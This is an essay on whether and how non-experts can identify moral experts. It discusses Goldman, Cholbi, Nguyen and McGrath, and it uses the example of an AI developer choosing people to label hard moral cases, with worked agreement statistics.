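# Identifying moral experts without an agreed moral ground truth

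## What is a moral expert, and why is one hard to recognize?

A moral expert is a person who judges what is right, wrong, good or bad much more reliably than most people. Philosophers disagree about whether moral experts exist, and those who think they do disagree about how anyone else could identify them. Plato raised a similar problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. People can now judge doctors fairly well by observing whether their patients recover. Ethics has no obvious equivalent test, yet hospitals, governments and companies still appoint people for their moral judgment.

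Suppose an AI developer needs people to label 200 hard moral cases as permissible or impermissible. Ten people apply, and the budget covers three. Two of the applicants are moral philosophers; the others are a hospital ethics consultant, a retired judge, a hospice nurse, a rabbi, a novelist, a debating coach, an economist and an aid worker. Nobody has an answer key, and the developer's staff don't trust their own opinions about the cases enough to grade anyone by them.

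An answer key would make the choice easy. An applicant who gets 80% of such cases right would score about 160 out of 200, and one who gets 65% right would score about 130. If success on one case is independent of success on another, the weaker applicant would outscore the stronger one by luck less than once in a thousand trials. Without a key, the developer has 200 labels from each applicant but cannot score them.

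### Superior reliability

Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, takes moral expertise to be mainly a matter of answering questions about the moral status of actions, and the value of states of affairs, significantly more reliably than the average person does. But being more reliable than average isn't enough. Lohmar imagines a society whose average member is so biased that she would answer moral questions much more accurately by tossing a coin. Someone there who does only slightly worse than chance is far more reliable than her neighbours, but it would be odd to call her an expert. Lohmar doubts the suggestion of a fixed bar, such as 75% correct, and prefers to say that an expert must do significantly better than chance. The developer needs a minimum standard of this kind as well as a ranking, because the best three of ten applicants might all be poor.

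A high rate of correct answers isn't sufficient either, according to the general account of expertise in Grundmann's chapter *Experts*. Someone who suspends judgment on nearly everything makes few mistakes but isn't an expert. (The same would be true of an applicant who labelled only the twelve easiest of 200 cases.) Grundmann also excludes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but passes on answers from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. A buyer of answers might not mind, since Max's are as good as his friend's, but a buyer who hired both men would pay for the same opinion twice. However, Grundmann does count the Indian mathematician Ramanujan as an expert, although he grasped correct solutions without having proofs of them. If that carries over to ethics, the hospice nurse could be the best judge of the ten without being able to explain any of their verdicts.

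### Judges, practitioners and analysts

People who talk about moral experts often have different abilities in mind, and Driver (2013), in *Moral Expertise*, traces some of the disagreement in the literature to this. She distinguishes expert judges, who are especially good at reaching correct moral judgments; expert practitioners, who act well more than others do; and expert analysts, who have greater insight into the nature of morality. She compares morality with language, and Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, spells the comparison out. One person speaks a language very fluently, another knows its grammar thoroughly, and another writes fine poetry in it. Each has a claim to be an expert in the language, but having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others.

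The developer wants verdicts, so it needs expert judges. The aid worker may have behaved better over twenty years than anyone else on the list, so she is a good candidate for expert practitioner. One of the philosophers may have written the standard book on what the word "wrong" means, which makes him an analyst. Either might also be a fine judge, but that would have to be shown separately. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, by Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, defends a similar separation. It argues that the people who give better moral guidance can be very different from those who live morally better lives, and it sees no reason to call only one group experts.

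Driver also holds that expertise is specific to a domain and relative to a comparison group. The retired judge might be an expert on punishment compared with the general public but unremarkable among judges. Cholbi makes the point about domains by noting that someone whose advice deserves trust on the morality of war may be no better than average on the morality of corporate accounting, and vice versa. If the 200 cases run from battlefield triage to tax avoidance, there may be no single correct ranking of the ten applicants.

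Ethics expertise is skill in clarifying moral problems, including their logic, concepts, theories and relevant facts. It looks like good moral judgment from outside, but a person may have one without the other. In one of the 200 cases, a man with advanced dementia has pneumonia. Years ago, when he was well, he signed a document refusing antibiotics in exactly this situation, but today he seems to enjoy his days. The question is whether the doctors may treat him. The hospital ethics consultant analyzes the case very well. She separates his earlier wishes from his present interests, knows how likely the drugs are to work, and notices that his daughter's argument for treatment would justify overriding every such document ever signed. She then has to choose a label, and despite her skill at analysis, she could still choose the wrong one more often than the nurse does.

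Some philosophers offer only clarification. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, describes philosophers who help others make more informed choices while leaving room for disagreement about how to weigh the theoretical costs and benefits. Others expect philosophical skill to lead to better moral judgments. Bina and colleagues cite Peter Singer's view that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time to gather information and think, may reasonably be expected to reach soundly based conclusions more often than someone without that knowledge and time. Niv (2021), in *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, treats philosophers' expertise as conditional and thinks it needs more empirical research.

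Philosophers disagree about whether their analytical skills come with better knowledge of what is right. Bina and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost 100 countries, in which almost 40% credited philosophers only with superior analytical skills on moral matters, while almost 50% also credited them with better knowledge of what is right to do on particular occasions. Because the respondents were rating their own profession, the figures measure its confidence in itself and can't settle whose verdicts are better. A selector can fairly easily test for ethics expertise, for instance by planting a fallacy in an argument and seeing who finds it. The developer may then mistake this for a test of moral expertise.

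### Goldman's novice and the missing eclipse

*Experts* (Alvin Goldman, 2001) gives the best-known analysis of the selector's position. It describes a novice faced with two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts by, and can't become an expert before having to decide. A scientist evaluating another scientist is better off, because she can check how far her colleague's views match her own. The developer's staff are novices in Goldman's sense, but they have some moral knowledge. As Cholbi remarks, almost everyone knows that there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people, but this knowledge does little to settle the 200 cases.

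Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another, without claiming that the list is complete:

- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other putative experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the rivals by "meta-experts" (people who assess expertise), including formal credentials;
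- evidence of the rivals' interests and biases;
- the rivals' past track records.

Novices have trouble identifying experts by their arguments. Much of an expert's argument rests on premises that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field of expertise and the novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion. Further agreement adds no evidence if everyone who agrees has copied one leader. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, since the certifying body passes candidates who have mastered the methods, and accept the propositions, that it considers fundamental. Evidence that one person is biased gives the novice a reason to trust her less, but it doesn't show that her rival is knowledgeable.

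Track records work differently because the same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Goldman's example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone outdoors in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, even without knowing what it is. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what will fix it but can tell when it is running again.

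This is why Goldman thinks that track records "may provide the novice's best source of evidence". A novice can read one without sharing any of the expert's beliefs. A good record is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Track records can also support other kinds of evidence. Once a few people have proved themselves, the novice has grounds for trusting those they trained and those they vouch for, so credentials and agreement rest on something that outsiders have checked. Goldman concedes that novices can only occasionally get a track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to collect one on each expert witness. He claims only that such checks are possible in principle and in some cases, and that this goes some way toward answering the sceptic.

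In the dementia case, we can later learn whether the man survived, whether he suffered and whether his daughter came to regret the decision. But there seems to be no equivalent of the eclipse, a later event that would let anyone see whether treating him was permissible. Bina and colleagues give a reason to think this difficulty is general. Measuring success in a field requires agreement about its ends, and the ends of acting morally are in dispute. If they are right, the loss extends beyond one of the five items, because credentials and agreement also lose the support that a few proven experts would have given them. The developer's two-way labels don't help, because a guesser would get about 100 of the 200 right. Some philosophers go further and argue that only moral experts can recognize moral experts, and that those experts don't need to (the credentials problem).

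### What the search assumes

The search for moral experts makes sense only under the small assumption that some moral judgments are better supported than others, regardless of who is judging. A reliable judge is then a person who usually reaches the better-supported verdict, whatever that support consists of.

Most people already act as if they can improve their moral judgments. Lohmar describes what they do before an important moral decision, such as whether to become vegetarian or how much to give to charity. They gather facts, weigh considerations, look for their own biases and talk to people whose judgment they respect, because they expect their later judgment to be more accurate than their first reaction. A sceptic can answer that the whole practice is a mistake, or that it improves only people's factual beliefs, but then has to explain why so many people are wrong to expect more accurate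 moral judgments from it.

Moral realists, who hold that moral facts exist independently of what anyone believes, can easily accept the assumption. As Davia and Palmira argue in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* (2015), many opponents of realism are also committed to objective answers. Christine Korsgaard, for example, derives morality from commitments that she thinks anyone must have to act at all. On her view, an act that violates Kant's categorical imperative (roughly, act only on principles you could will everyone to follow) is wrong from every point of view, and one person could be better than another at recognizing this.

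Expressivists hold that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe a fact. The crude form of this view leaves no room for experts, since a boo is no more accurate than a cheer. But sophisticated expressivists such as Simon Blackburn try to justify ordinary talk of truth, error and improvement. The search for experts makes sense on their view because an attitude can rest on ignorance, conflict with the person's other attitudes, or fail to survive reflection, and people differ in how well they avoid these faults. Driver similarly says in a note that some standard of assessment is required, but that "appropriate" and "inappropriate" would do if "true" and "false" were unavailable. A thoroughgoing relativism does rule out the search, because if each person's own commitments determine what is right for that person, we can't ask which of ten strangers is most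 reliable about what is right.

The assumption doesn't guarantee that experts exist. Davia and Palmira consider a philosopher who says that controversial acts such as abortion are borderline cases of "permissible", where there is an answer but nobody is in a position to know it. They reply that torturing babies for fun is not a borderline case, so vagueness can't rule out all moral expertise. This is true, but nobody needs an expert to judge that case. The developer's cases are hard, and all ten applicants may be guessing on some of them.

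### Recognizing an expert and deferring to one

Whether a novice can identify an expert and whether the novice should follow the expert's advice are separate questions. *Moral Experts, Deference & Disagreement* (Matheson, Nobis and McElreath, 2018) lists them separately, and the distinction matters because the doubts about deference are strong. In an example from Davia and Palmira, Luc asks Sarah where Tartu is and believes her when she says it is in Estonia, which nobody finds objectionable. John asks Stephanie, whom he regards as a moral expert, whether eating meat is permissible, and he believes that it is on her word alone. This does seem suspicious, but it would not if Stephanie had only supplied a fact, such as which charity saves the most lives per dollar. The suspicion applies to "pure" deference, where one person takes a moral conclusion from another although both know the same non-moral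 facts and are equally clear-headed. Because the suspicion concerns what John does with Stephanie's answer, she may still be very reliable, and he may have good grounds for thinking so.

Philosophers also disagree about how far to defer to someone recognized as an expert. Grundmann holds that identifying someone as an expert justifies deferring to her judgments regardless of one's other reasons, though he acknowledges that this is controversial. Lohmar more cautiously suggests that a novice could treat the expert's verdict as evidence to combine with his own, and that a contrary verdict should at least make him think again. A developer that trains a model on three people's labels without reviewing them defers to those people almost completely, while one that uses the labels only to find out which of its own verdicts to reconsider hardly defers at all. Both need to know whom to hire, but a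 bad choice does far more harm when nobody reviews the labels.

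## Can someone who lacks moral expertise recognize it in another person?

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance (roughly, self-control and good sense) as knowing what one knows and doesn't know. Socrates says this knowledge would be very useful if it let us examine other people as well as ourselves. We could then leave each job to someone who knew how to do it, and households and cities would run without mistakes.

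Socrates argues that a general knowledge of knowledge isn't enough to recognize an expert. We know health through medicine and harmony through music, so a man with only this general knowledge might see that a doctor knew something, but not that it was medicine. To find that out, an examiner would have to look at cases of health and disease and check whether the doctor spoke truly and acted rightly in them. Only someone with medical knowledge could check either. The examiner would therefore have to be a doctor himself, and Socrates concludes that people can recognize only fellow members of their own craft.

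The argument applies better to justice, which Socrates mentions in the same passage, than it applies to medicine, because checking whether someone speaks truly about justice seems to require knowing something about justice. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, counts Scott LaBarge's *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997) among several attempts to show that moral experts are hard to find for roughly this reason.

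The principle that only an expert can test an expert also raises a problem for Socrates, who denies having moral knowledge but spends much of Plato's early dialogues cross-examining people who claim to have it. If the principle is true, it is unclear how he could tell that they lack it. Henry (2023), in *Socrates the Expert*, argues that Socrates has an unusual expertise in recognizing experts, and that the dialogues contain a procedure for doing so. But Henry also thinks this account supports Socrates' argument that nobody can be an expert in ethics. A developer that accepted both conclusions could use the procedure to test its ten applicants, but would expect none of them to pass.

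### The credentials problem

In 2007 Michael Cholbi turned the ancient worry into an argument that nobody can make use of moral experts. He doesn't deny that they exist (though he requires them to be moved to follow their own advice), and he accepts that they could recognize one another. His argument concerns everybody else, and it runs as follows:

1. A person who isn't a moral expert can't tell correct moral advice from incorrect advice in a difficult case.
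2. Nor can that person tell good moral reasons from bad ones.
3. A supposed moral expert has nothing else to show that would reveal their reliability to an outsider.
4. So a person who isn't a moral expert can't identify one.
5. Moral experts can identify one another, but they don't need moral advice.
6. So nobody who needs a moral expert can find one.

Suppose the ethics consultant thinks the doctors may treat the man with dementia and the hospice nurse thinks they may not. The developer's staff can't tell whose advice is correct unless they know whether the treatment is permissible, which is what they are paying to find out. If they ask for reasons, the nurse might say that a promise to the man's earlier self outweighs the pleasure he now takes in his days, but then the staff have to decide whether it does. Looking for moral sensitivity doesn't help either, because they can't tell whether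 someone notices the important details unless they know which details are important. It would also be risky to hire whoever seems most intelligent, because, as Nguyen reports, Julia Driver observed that an aura of intelligence isn't closely correlated with moral expertise.

In 2018, Cholbi again defended the claim that experts don't need advice, which may seem the easiest to deny. He says that trusting someone's testimony means having confidence in it although you can't fully verify it yourself. Two quantum physicists can check each other's claims, so they typically don't need to trust each other. He also considers a lawyer who hires another lawyer because self-interest would spoil her judgment in her own case. She is still an expert in law, but he says that here she is in effect a non-expert deferring to an expert.

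This reply protects one premise by giving up another. If the lawyer is a non-expert about her own case, then some non-experts are good at choosing experts, since an experienced lawyer knows which colleagues prepare badly and which win. If she is still an expert, then experts sometimes need advice. Cholbi's conclusion follows only if the people who need advice can't recognize a good adviser, but the lawyer needs advice and can recognize one.

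### Cognitive islands

Cholbi also needs the premise that a supposed moral expert has nothing else to show. Experts in many other fields do, and Nguyen explains the difference. He calls a domain "obvious" if the average adult can see whether its practitioners succeed. You can test someone who claims to be an expert axe-thrower by handing him an axe and pointing at a target. The test for aeronautical engineering is less direct. Nguyen can barely understand what an engineer says about airplanes, but planes rarely fall down, so he trusts the profession as a whole and therefore gives weight to its licenses and peer review. In a "subtle" domain, outsiders have no such test. Nguyen admits that he can't distinguish a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage.

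Novices can sometimes identify experts even in a subtle domain. Particle physics is subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors run and bombs explode. This gives us reason to trust the engineers, and therefore the physicists they depend on. The philosopher Philip Kitcher calls this "indirect calibration". A domain is isolated if it has no such link to another domain with a test that outsiders can use. A domain that is both subtle and isolated is a cognitive island, and only people with expertise in it can evaluate other people's expertise.

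Nguyen points out that Cholbi never considers indirect calibration, so Cholbi's argument shows at most that morality is subtle. If morality is also isolated, the result is what Nguyen calls the strong credentials problem. He finds it plausible that morality is isolated, because an immoral person won't recognize a good moral recommendation as good, and no other field seems to depend on moral results the way engineering depends on physics. However, he doesn't argue for this at length, and he allows that perfect islands may not exist.

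Nguyen suggests calling a domain a "cognitive swamp" if it is very hard for outsiders to check but is not a perfect island. He takes the example of high-end finance from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks that its obscurity to outsiders best explains the mortgage crash. Everyone could eventually see the results in finance, but too late to help anyone who had trusted the wrong bankers. If morality is a swamp, it has the difficulties of an island in a milder form.

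### Advice between partial experts

If the strong credentials problem makes experts useless in ethics, it makes them useless on every other island too. Nguyen thinks this shows something has gone wrong. If music is an island, only people who know music can identify musical experts, and by Cholbi's reasoning those people have no use for musical advice. But Nguyen has plenty of musical training, and he regularly asks other trained musicians which albums to buy or who is the best voice teacher in town.

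Nguyen blames an all-or-nothing picture of expertise. To cover everyone, Cholbi's argument has to count anybody who falls short of being an expert as a "non-expert", but it is convincing only for complete novices. Most people who want moral advice are somewhere in between. They can make some moral judgments well and know that they make others badly. Defending the strong credentials problem would require arguing that partial knowledge is no help in finding someone who knows more, and he describes three cases, each told by a first-person narrator, in which it does help.

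In *Faster*, the narrator and his friend Samantha almost always agree about cases that both have considered carefully, but she reaches in moments conclusions that take him a month. A student plagiarizes and then claims not to have understood how citation works, and the narrator must decide at once whether to report the plagiarism to the dean. Samantha thinks the student should have another chance, and he defers to her. He has no opinion about this student yet, so he isn't just choosing the friend who agrees with him. He has a kind of track record for her, because he has checked her quick answers against his own slow ones.

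The developer's staff could do the same by spending a month on ten of the 200 cases, writing down their verdicts, and then checking which applicants had reached those verdicts on the first day. The result would be useful if the staff are good moral judges who are short of time, but much less useful if they would be just as unreliable with more time.

*Blind Spot*, which Nguyen adapts from Karen Jones, goes further because the narrator couldn't work out the answer even with more time. He judges most moral matters well but knows he is bad at racial sensitivity, because jokes he thought harmless have hurt people. When he asks his friend Jed about a Day of the Dead costume for Halloween, Jed says it is insensitive. The narrator still can't see the problem, but he trusts Jed and goes as Thor. He reasons that Jed is clear-sighted about the moral matters the narrator can judge, so he is probably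 clear-sighted about this one too.

The inference depends on moral reliability carrying over from one subject to another. Nguyen replies that he assumed only that morality as a whole is cut off from other domains, and that its parts may still be connected. This is consistent, but Cholbi himself holds that moral expertise can be highly specific to a domain, and the more specific it is, the less we can infer about Jed's judgment of costumes from his good sense about other things. The narrator also says that he wouldn't trust just anybody about race, because he thinks plenty of people are oversensitive or humorless, while Jed "doesn't overreact". But he has just admitted that he can't tell what counts as an overreaction about race, so he may have rejected better advisers and kept the friend who objects least often. Jed's advice will probably still help, since he did object to the costume, but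 the narrator has less reason to think that he has found an expert.

In *Corroborate*, the narrator thinks that his spouse said something subtly hurtful, but he suspects himself of being oversensitive. He calls a close friend, Jenny, whom he considers morally trustworthy. She reacts strongly and agrees that the remark was malicious, and he decides to raise it that night. He doesn't defer to Jenny, because he already held the view that she confirms. Her opinion makes him more confident in it. (It would be better evidence if she had also heard from the spouse.)

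Nguyen thinks that most people have a "blurry spot" about their own conduct and rely on others to notice what they miss. He admits that he can become so absorbed in a philosophy paper that he fails to notice his own rudeness. Once someone points it out, he can see for himself that he was rude. He argues that other people's silence can also be evidence. Sanford Goldberg observes that we know no meteor hit a major city yesterday, because someone would have told us by now. Similarly, if your friends are perceptive and would speak up, the fact that they haven't complained lately is a small reason to think you haven't behaved badly.

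These cases refute the claim that nobody can use moral experts, but they don't give everyone a way to find them. Nguyen accepts that a complete novice still can't solve the strong credentials problem. He also agrees with Sarah McGrath that no test of moral expertise will satisfy people who disagree deeply about morality. The narrator has a private reason for trust, which someone with other moral views could reasonably reject.

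### Judging someone to be better than oneself

Even a competent judge may have trouble ranking anyone above himself. The narrator picked Samantha, Jed and Jenny largely because their judgments matched his on matters where he trusted his own. If expertise is measured by agreement with him, nobody can score higher than a person who always agrees. He will treat any disagreement as the other person's mistake and lower his opinion of them. He could find people as good as he is, but he could never have grounds for thinking that anyone was better. Nguyen calls this the agreement problem and notes that Thomas Kelly once suggested something similar, that disagreement about morality disqualifies the other person from counting as one's equal in judgment.

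This way of judging can rank a worse applicant above a better one. Suppose a selector labels the 200 cases himself and gets 70% right, while an applicant gets 90% right and makes mistakes unrelated to the selector's. They will both be right on about 126 cases and both wrong on about 6, so their labels will match on about 132. The applicant will be right on about 54 of the remaining 68 or so, which means a selector who counts every difference against the applicant will be wrong about four times out of five. An applicant who shared all of the selector's opinions would match him on all 200 cases and look like the best judge, although he would get only 140 right.

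Nguyen answers that we can also look at how an agreement came about. In *Challenger*, the narrator's academic advisor, Scott, keeps producing new arguments against the narrator's considered views. On reflection, the narrator usually finds these arguments better than his own grounds and changes his mind, and his earlier judgments come to seem naive. The two men end up agreeing, but Scott almost always held the shared view first. This gives the narrator a reason to think Scott is the better judge, without his needing to know in advance which of them is right. Similarly, the selector could go through the 68 disputed cases with the applicant. If the applicant repeatedly persuades him, and he hardly ever persuades the applicant, he has grounds for ranking the applicant above himself.

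In *Explainer*, by contrast, nobody changes their mind. The narrator has strong moral intuitions that shift between similar cases in ways he can't explain, and he worries that they are incoherent. His friend Judith shares these intuitions and can explain them, and her explanations seem right to him once he hears them. Nguyen takes this as a reason to think that Judith understands more than the narrator does. Nguyen adds a case from aesthetics, in which a friend named Xiu points out details in a work of art that the narrator had missed but then recognizes as important. In a moral version, the hospice nurse might mention that the man with dementia becomes terrified whenever someone puts a needle in his arm, and the staff might see at once that they should have asked about this.

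The agreement problem is therefore not a strict limit, and a person can rationally come to think that someone else is a better moral judge. But the evidence in these cases varies in strength. Xiu and the nurse point out something others can see for themselves, and recognizing its relevance takes only modest judgment. Scott has to persuade the narrator by argument, so the narrator's evidence is only as good as his ability to tell when he ought to be persuaded. A recruit to a fanatical movement might also report that his teacher kept winning the argument and that his old views now seem naive. Judith gives the weakest evidence, because she shows only that she understands the narrator's outlook better than he does, which she could do equally well if the outlook were mistaken. Nguyen himself describes a thoroughly selfish reader who finds that the novelist Ayn Rand echoes his views, admires how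 clearly she puts them, and comes to treat her books as holy writ.

### Runaway echo chambers

The selfish reader has done nothing that the narrator of *Explainer* didn't do. He used his own moral sense to choose an authority, and his moral sense was bad. Nguyen thinks that this danger remains after the credentials problem and the agreement problem have been answered. A person with fairly good judgment can use it to find better judges and learn from them, but a member of the Ku Klux Klan will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway personal echo chamber, and says that people are threatened with one under three conditions:

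1. They rely on other experts to check and reinforce their own abilities and beliefs.
2. They use their own abilities and beliefs to evaluate those experts.
3. They have no check on failure, whether their own or that of the experts as a group, that works independently of their own abilities.

Recognizing expertise you lack is much harder in ethics than in a field like car repair, where a layperson can check the results. Someone with foolish ideas about engines may choose a foolish mechanic, but even he will notice when the car won't start. If he chose a foolish moral adviser, he would have to notice the failure with the same moral judgment that led him to choose badly.

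A personal echo chamber can form without manipulation or laziness. A conscientious man who checks his moral opinions with the people he considers wisest will become more confident in his errors if he is badly wrong about who is wise. When he meets others who share his errors, they will reinforce one another. Nguyen suspects that social media speeds this up by giving each person more advisers to choose from. People usually associate echo chambers with manipulation, as in a study Nguyen discusses by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella, which describes how Rush Limbaugh and Fox News alienated their audience from other sources of information. Many of the claims in that case concerned subjects such as climate change and medicine, where outsiders can run some tests, so Jamieson and Cappella explain the audience's persistence partly by its preference for comfort over critical thinking.

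The same arithmetic shows where the danger begins. Let *p* be the share of cases that the selector judges correctly and *q* the share that an applicant judges correctly. With two possible labels, their verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong. If the applicant's mistakes are unrelated to the selector's, the expected rate of agreement is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*.

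Agreement rises with the applicant's reliability only if the selector is right more than half the time (2*p* − 1 > 0). The table gives the expected number of matching labels out of 200.

| Selector's own accuracy | Applicant who is 90% right | Applicant who is 60% right | Applicant who is 30% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 132 | 108 | 84 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 84 | 96 | 108 |

A selector who is right 70% of the time will agree most with the best of three applicants, but one who is right 40% of the time will rank them in the opposite order. Suppose this second selector hires the worst applicant and adopts all of that person's opinions, so that he is now right only 30% of the time. If he then compares three new applicants with the same range of ability, the worst will match him on 116 labels, up from 108, and the best on only 68, down from 84. He would naturally take his chosen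 advisers' greater agreement with him as a sign of progress, even though his opinions have become less accurate.

This supports Nguyen's remark that the process corrects itself only if our initial abilities are more right than wrong, but it also suggests that his condition is too weak. The selector in the earlier example was right on 70% of the cases, yet he would still have preferred an applicant who shared all of his mistakes to one who was right on 90%. Being more right than wrong protects a selector from advisers' errors when they are unrelated to his own, but people who choose advisers by moral sympathy are likely to choose ones who share their errors.

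### Starting from poor judgment

Nguyen's cases are little help to a person whose judgment is poor throughout. If his considered opinions are wrong, a friend like Samantha will give him the wrong answer sooner. A friend like Jenny will confirm a grievance he ought to drop. He will learn nothing from his friends' silence about his behaviour, because he chose friends who don't object to it. He may meet someone like Scott, but bad arguments may persuade him and good ones may not.

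But few people are this bad, and Nguyen overstates his conclusion when he calls runaway echo chambers "inevitable and inescapable". In one of his examples, a man who admires pick-up artists chooses them as moral guides and learns from them to lie to women and manipulate them. This man presumably still knows that there is something wrong with deceiving people, since Cholbi thinks very few people lack that knowledge. He would object if a business partner lied to him, so a critic could ask him why women are an exception. Nguyen can't easily deny that this might work, because *Blind Spot* relies on the same idea, that good judgment in one part of morality can help with another.

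The narrator of *Blind Spot* can work around his weakness because he knows about it. He hurt people, they let him know, and he took their reactions seriously. The pupil of the pick-up artists may have had the same reactions from women and learned from his teachers to ignore them. A person can therefore work around poor judgment in one area if he has evidence of it and hasn't already explained the evidence away. The developer's staff are in a reasonable position, since they admit that they can't judge the 200 cases. But they would learn little by testing the applicants on easy cases, where the staff's own judgment is sound, because nearly everybody would pass. They need cases that are hard enough to separate the applicants but still within the staff's competence, and they may not know which cases those are.

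The pupil is also unlikely to look for a critic. If one reaches him, it will probably be someone he didn't choose for her moral views, such as a sister or a colleague. Most defenders of relying on moral testimony treat it as a second-best arrangement that makes up for our defects. Paddy McShane's *The Non-Remedial Value of Dependence on Moral Testimony* (2018) argues that its value goes beyond this, and points to close relationships, in which people depend on one another's moral testimony all the time. If that is right, the pupil may have good reason to take his sister's word seriously without first establishing that she is a moral expert. Her word may still be unreliable, since families can share terrible moral views and people choose their friends and partners partly because they see things the same way. McShane's argument is about whether depending on others is good, and a selector who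 wants the most accurate of ten strangers has no close relationship with any of them.

Nguyen thinks people can't easily escape an echo chamber on an island by being more careful, because they would use the same faulty judgment to examine both sides. He compares this with a problem that Thomas Kelly described. People tend to examine opposing arguments more harshly than arguments for their own side, so they grow more certain over time. Someone who learns that he does this can correct for it by examining his own side just as harshly.

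Bert Baumgaertner has studied a more radical remedy called Impartiality, in which people let everyone influence them and don't filter their sources for expertise. According to Nguyen, this worked in Baumgaertner's computer models only when the more confident agents were also more likely to be correct. Otherwise, the beliefs that spread were the ones that agents already held most stubbornly. Nguyen also doubts that anyone could distrust their own judgment so completely, and he hopes for some solution between Impartiality and relying on oneself.

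One compromise would be to choose some advisers by a method that ignores the selector's moral opinions, such as a lottery. With the three applicants in the table, a lottery would hire someone who is right 60% of the time on average. That is much better than a selector who is right 40% of the time would do on his own, since his method picks the applicant who is right 30% of the time, but a selector who is right 70% of the time would do worse with the lottery because his method picks the best of the three. Neither selector can tell which kind he is from how much the applicants agree with him.

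## Is there any independent check on moral judgment?

A selector could check his own moral judgment if he had a test that didn't rely on anybody's moral opinions. Eyesight has such a test, so two people who disagree about which of them sees better can usually settle it by reading an optician's chart. In a passage that Nguyen quotes, the philosopher Sarah McGrath writes that "we possess no analogue to an eye exam" for finding out whose moral vision is askew. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), she uses the lack of such a test to argue that our beliefs about controversial moral questions don't amount to knowledge.

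### McGrath's argument

McGrath starts with a disagreement about a train. You think it leaves at 9.15, and your friend Alice thinks it leaves at 9.30. If you know that Alice used an old timetable, you have a reason to think the mistake is hers. Without such a reason, you don't know when the train leaves, even if you are right. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, defends McGrath but adds a qualification her argument needs, which is that your reason for suspecting Alice must be independent of the disagreement. You can't dismiss her just because you remember reading 9.15.

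The whole argument can be set out in six steps:

1. If someone disagrees with you, and you have no more independent reason to suspect them of error than to suspect yourself, you don't know that you are right.
2. Near-universal agreement with you would be such a reason, but on controversial questions there isn't any.
3. The agreement of experts would also be such a reason, but only if you can tell who the experts are.
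4. To identify experts, you need an independent check on their reliability, and the check must not be seriously controversial itself.
5. There is no such check on moral reliability.
6. So you have no more reason to suspect your opponents on controversial moral questions than to suspect yourself, and you don't know the answers.

She has in mind questions such as whether abortion, the death penalty and eating meat are permissible, and how much we must give to people in need. Philosophers with "steadfast" views of disagreement reject the first step, since they think you may often keep your belief when an equal disagrees with you. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, points out a gap in the last step. Even if nobody can identify moral experts, there might be other reasons to think that one side is more likely to be mistaken.

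In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath says that moral questions do have objectively correct answers and that there is nothing wrong in principle with deferring to someone who knows them. But it is hard to identify that person when, for example, the utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard disagree. McGrath thinks that ethics differs from other fields only in how hard this is, and that we might be able to identify the experts if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree.

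### A test that both sides would accept

McGrath's argument resembles Cholbi's argument that only moral experts can recognize moral experts, but McGrath asks for more. Cholbi asks whether someone who needs advice could ever find a good adviser. Private evidence, like the narrator's evidence about Jed in *Blind Spot*, would be enough for that. McGrath wants a test that people on both sides of a dispute would accept, which Nguyen calls a "public license". Such a test would be very useful, because people who agreed about who the experts were could defer to them on everything else.

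Nguyen thinks a public license is impossible if morality is a cognitive island and people disagree about it substantially. Arch-conservatives and ultra-liberals can't settle a dispute about health care by consulting experts, because each side will choose experts according to its own moral views. Even if libertarians and progressives accept the same people as economists, they may disagree about which of them to trust. Nguyen allows that a group with a shared moral outlook could have an internal license. A Catholic hospital could choose its ethicists this way, but a developer whose model will answer questions from people of every outlook has no such group to appeal to.

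If a public test must be one that nobody rejects, even science doesn't have one. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll raise this objection using the example of the earth's age. Some creationist pastors believe that the earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted fossils to make it look older. They reject the fossil record as a check on who is right, so McGrath's standard seems to imply that biologists don't know the earth is millions of years old. Cosker-Rowland found this objection persuasive in the survey *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (2017), but the 2019 chapter argues in response that, other things being equal, we have an independent reason to prefer a theory that requires fewer new kinds of things. Unlike the biologists' theory, the pastors' theory requires a supernatural being to explain the fossils.

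The reply works because creationists generally accept this standard too, and Cosker-Rowland knows of none who reject it. A test can therefore be fair even if the losing side denies that it has lost, as long as that side accepts the standard. A check on moral judgment is more likely to meet this requirement than to produce a result that everyone accepts.

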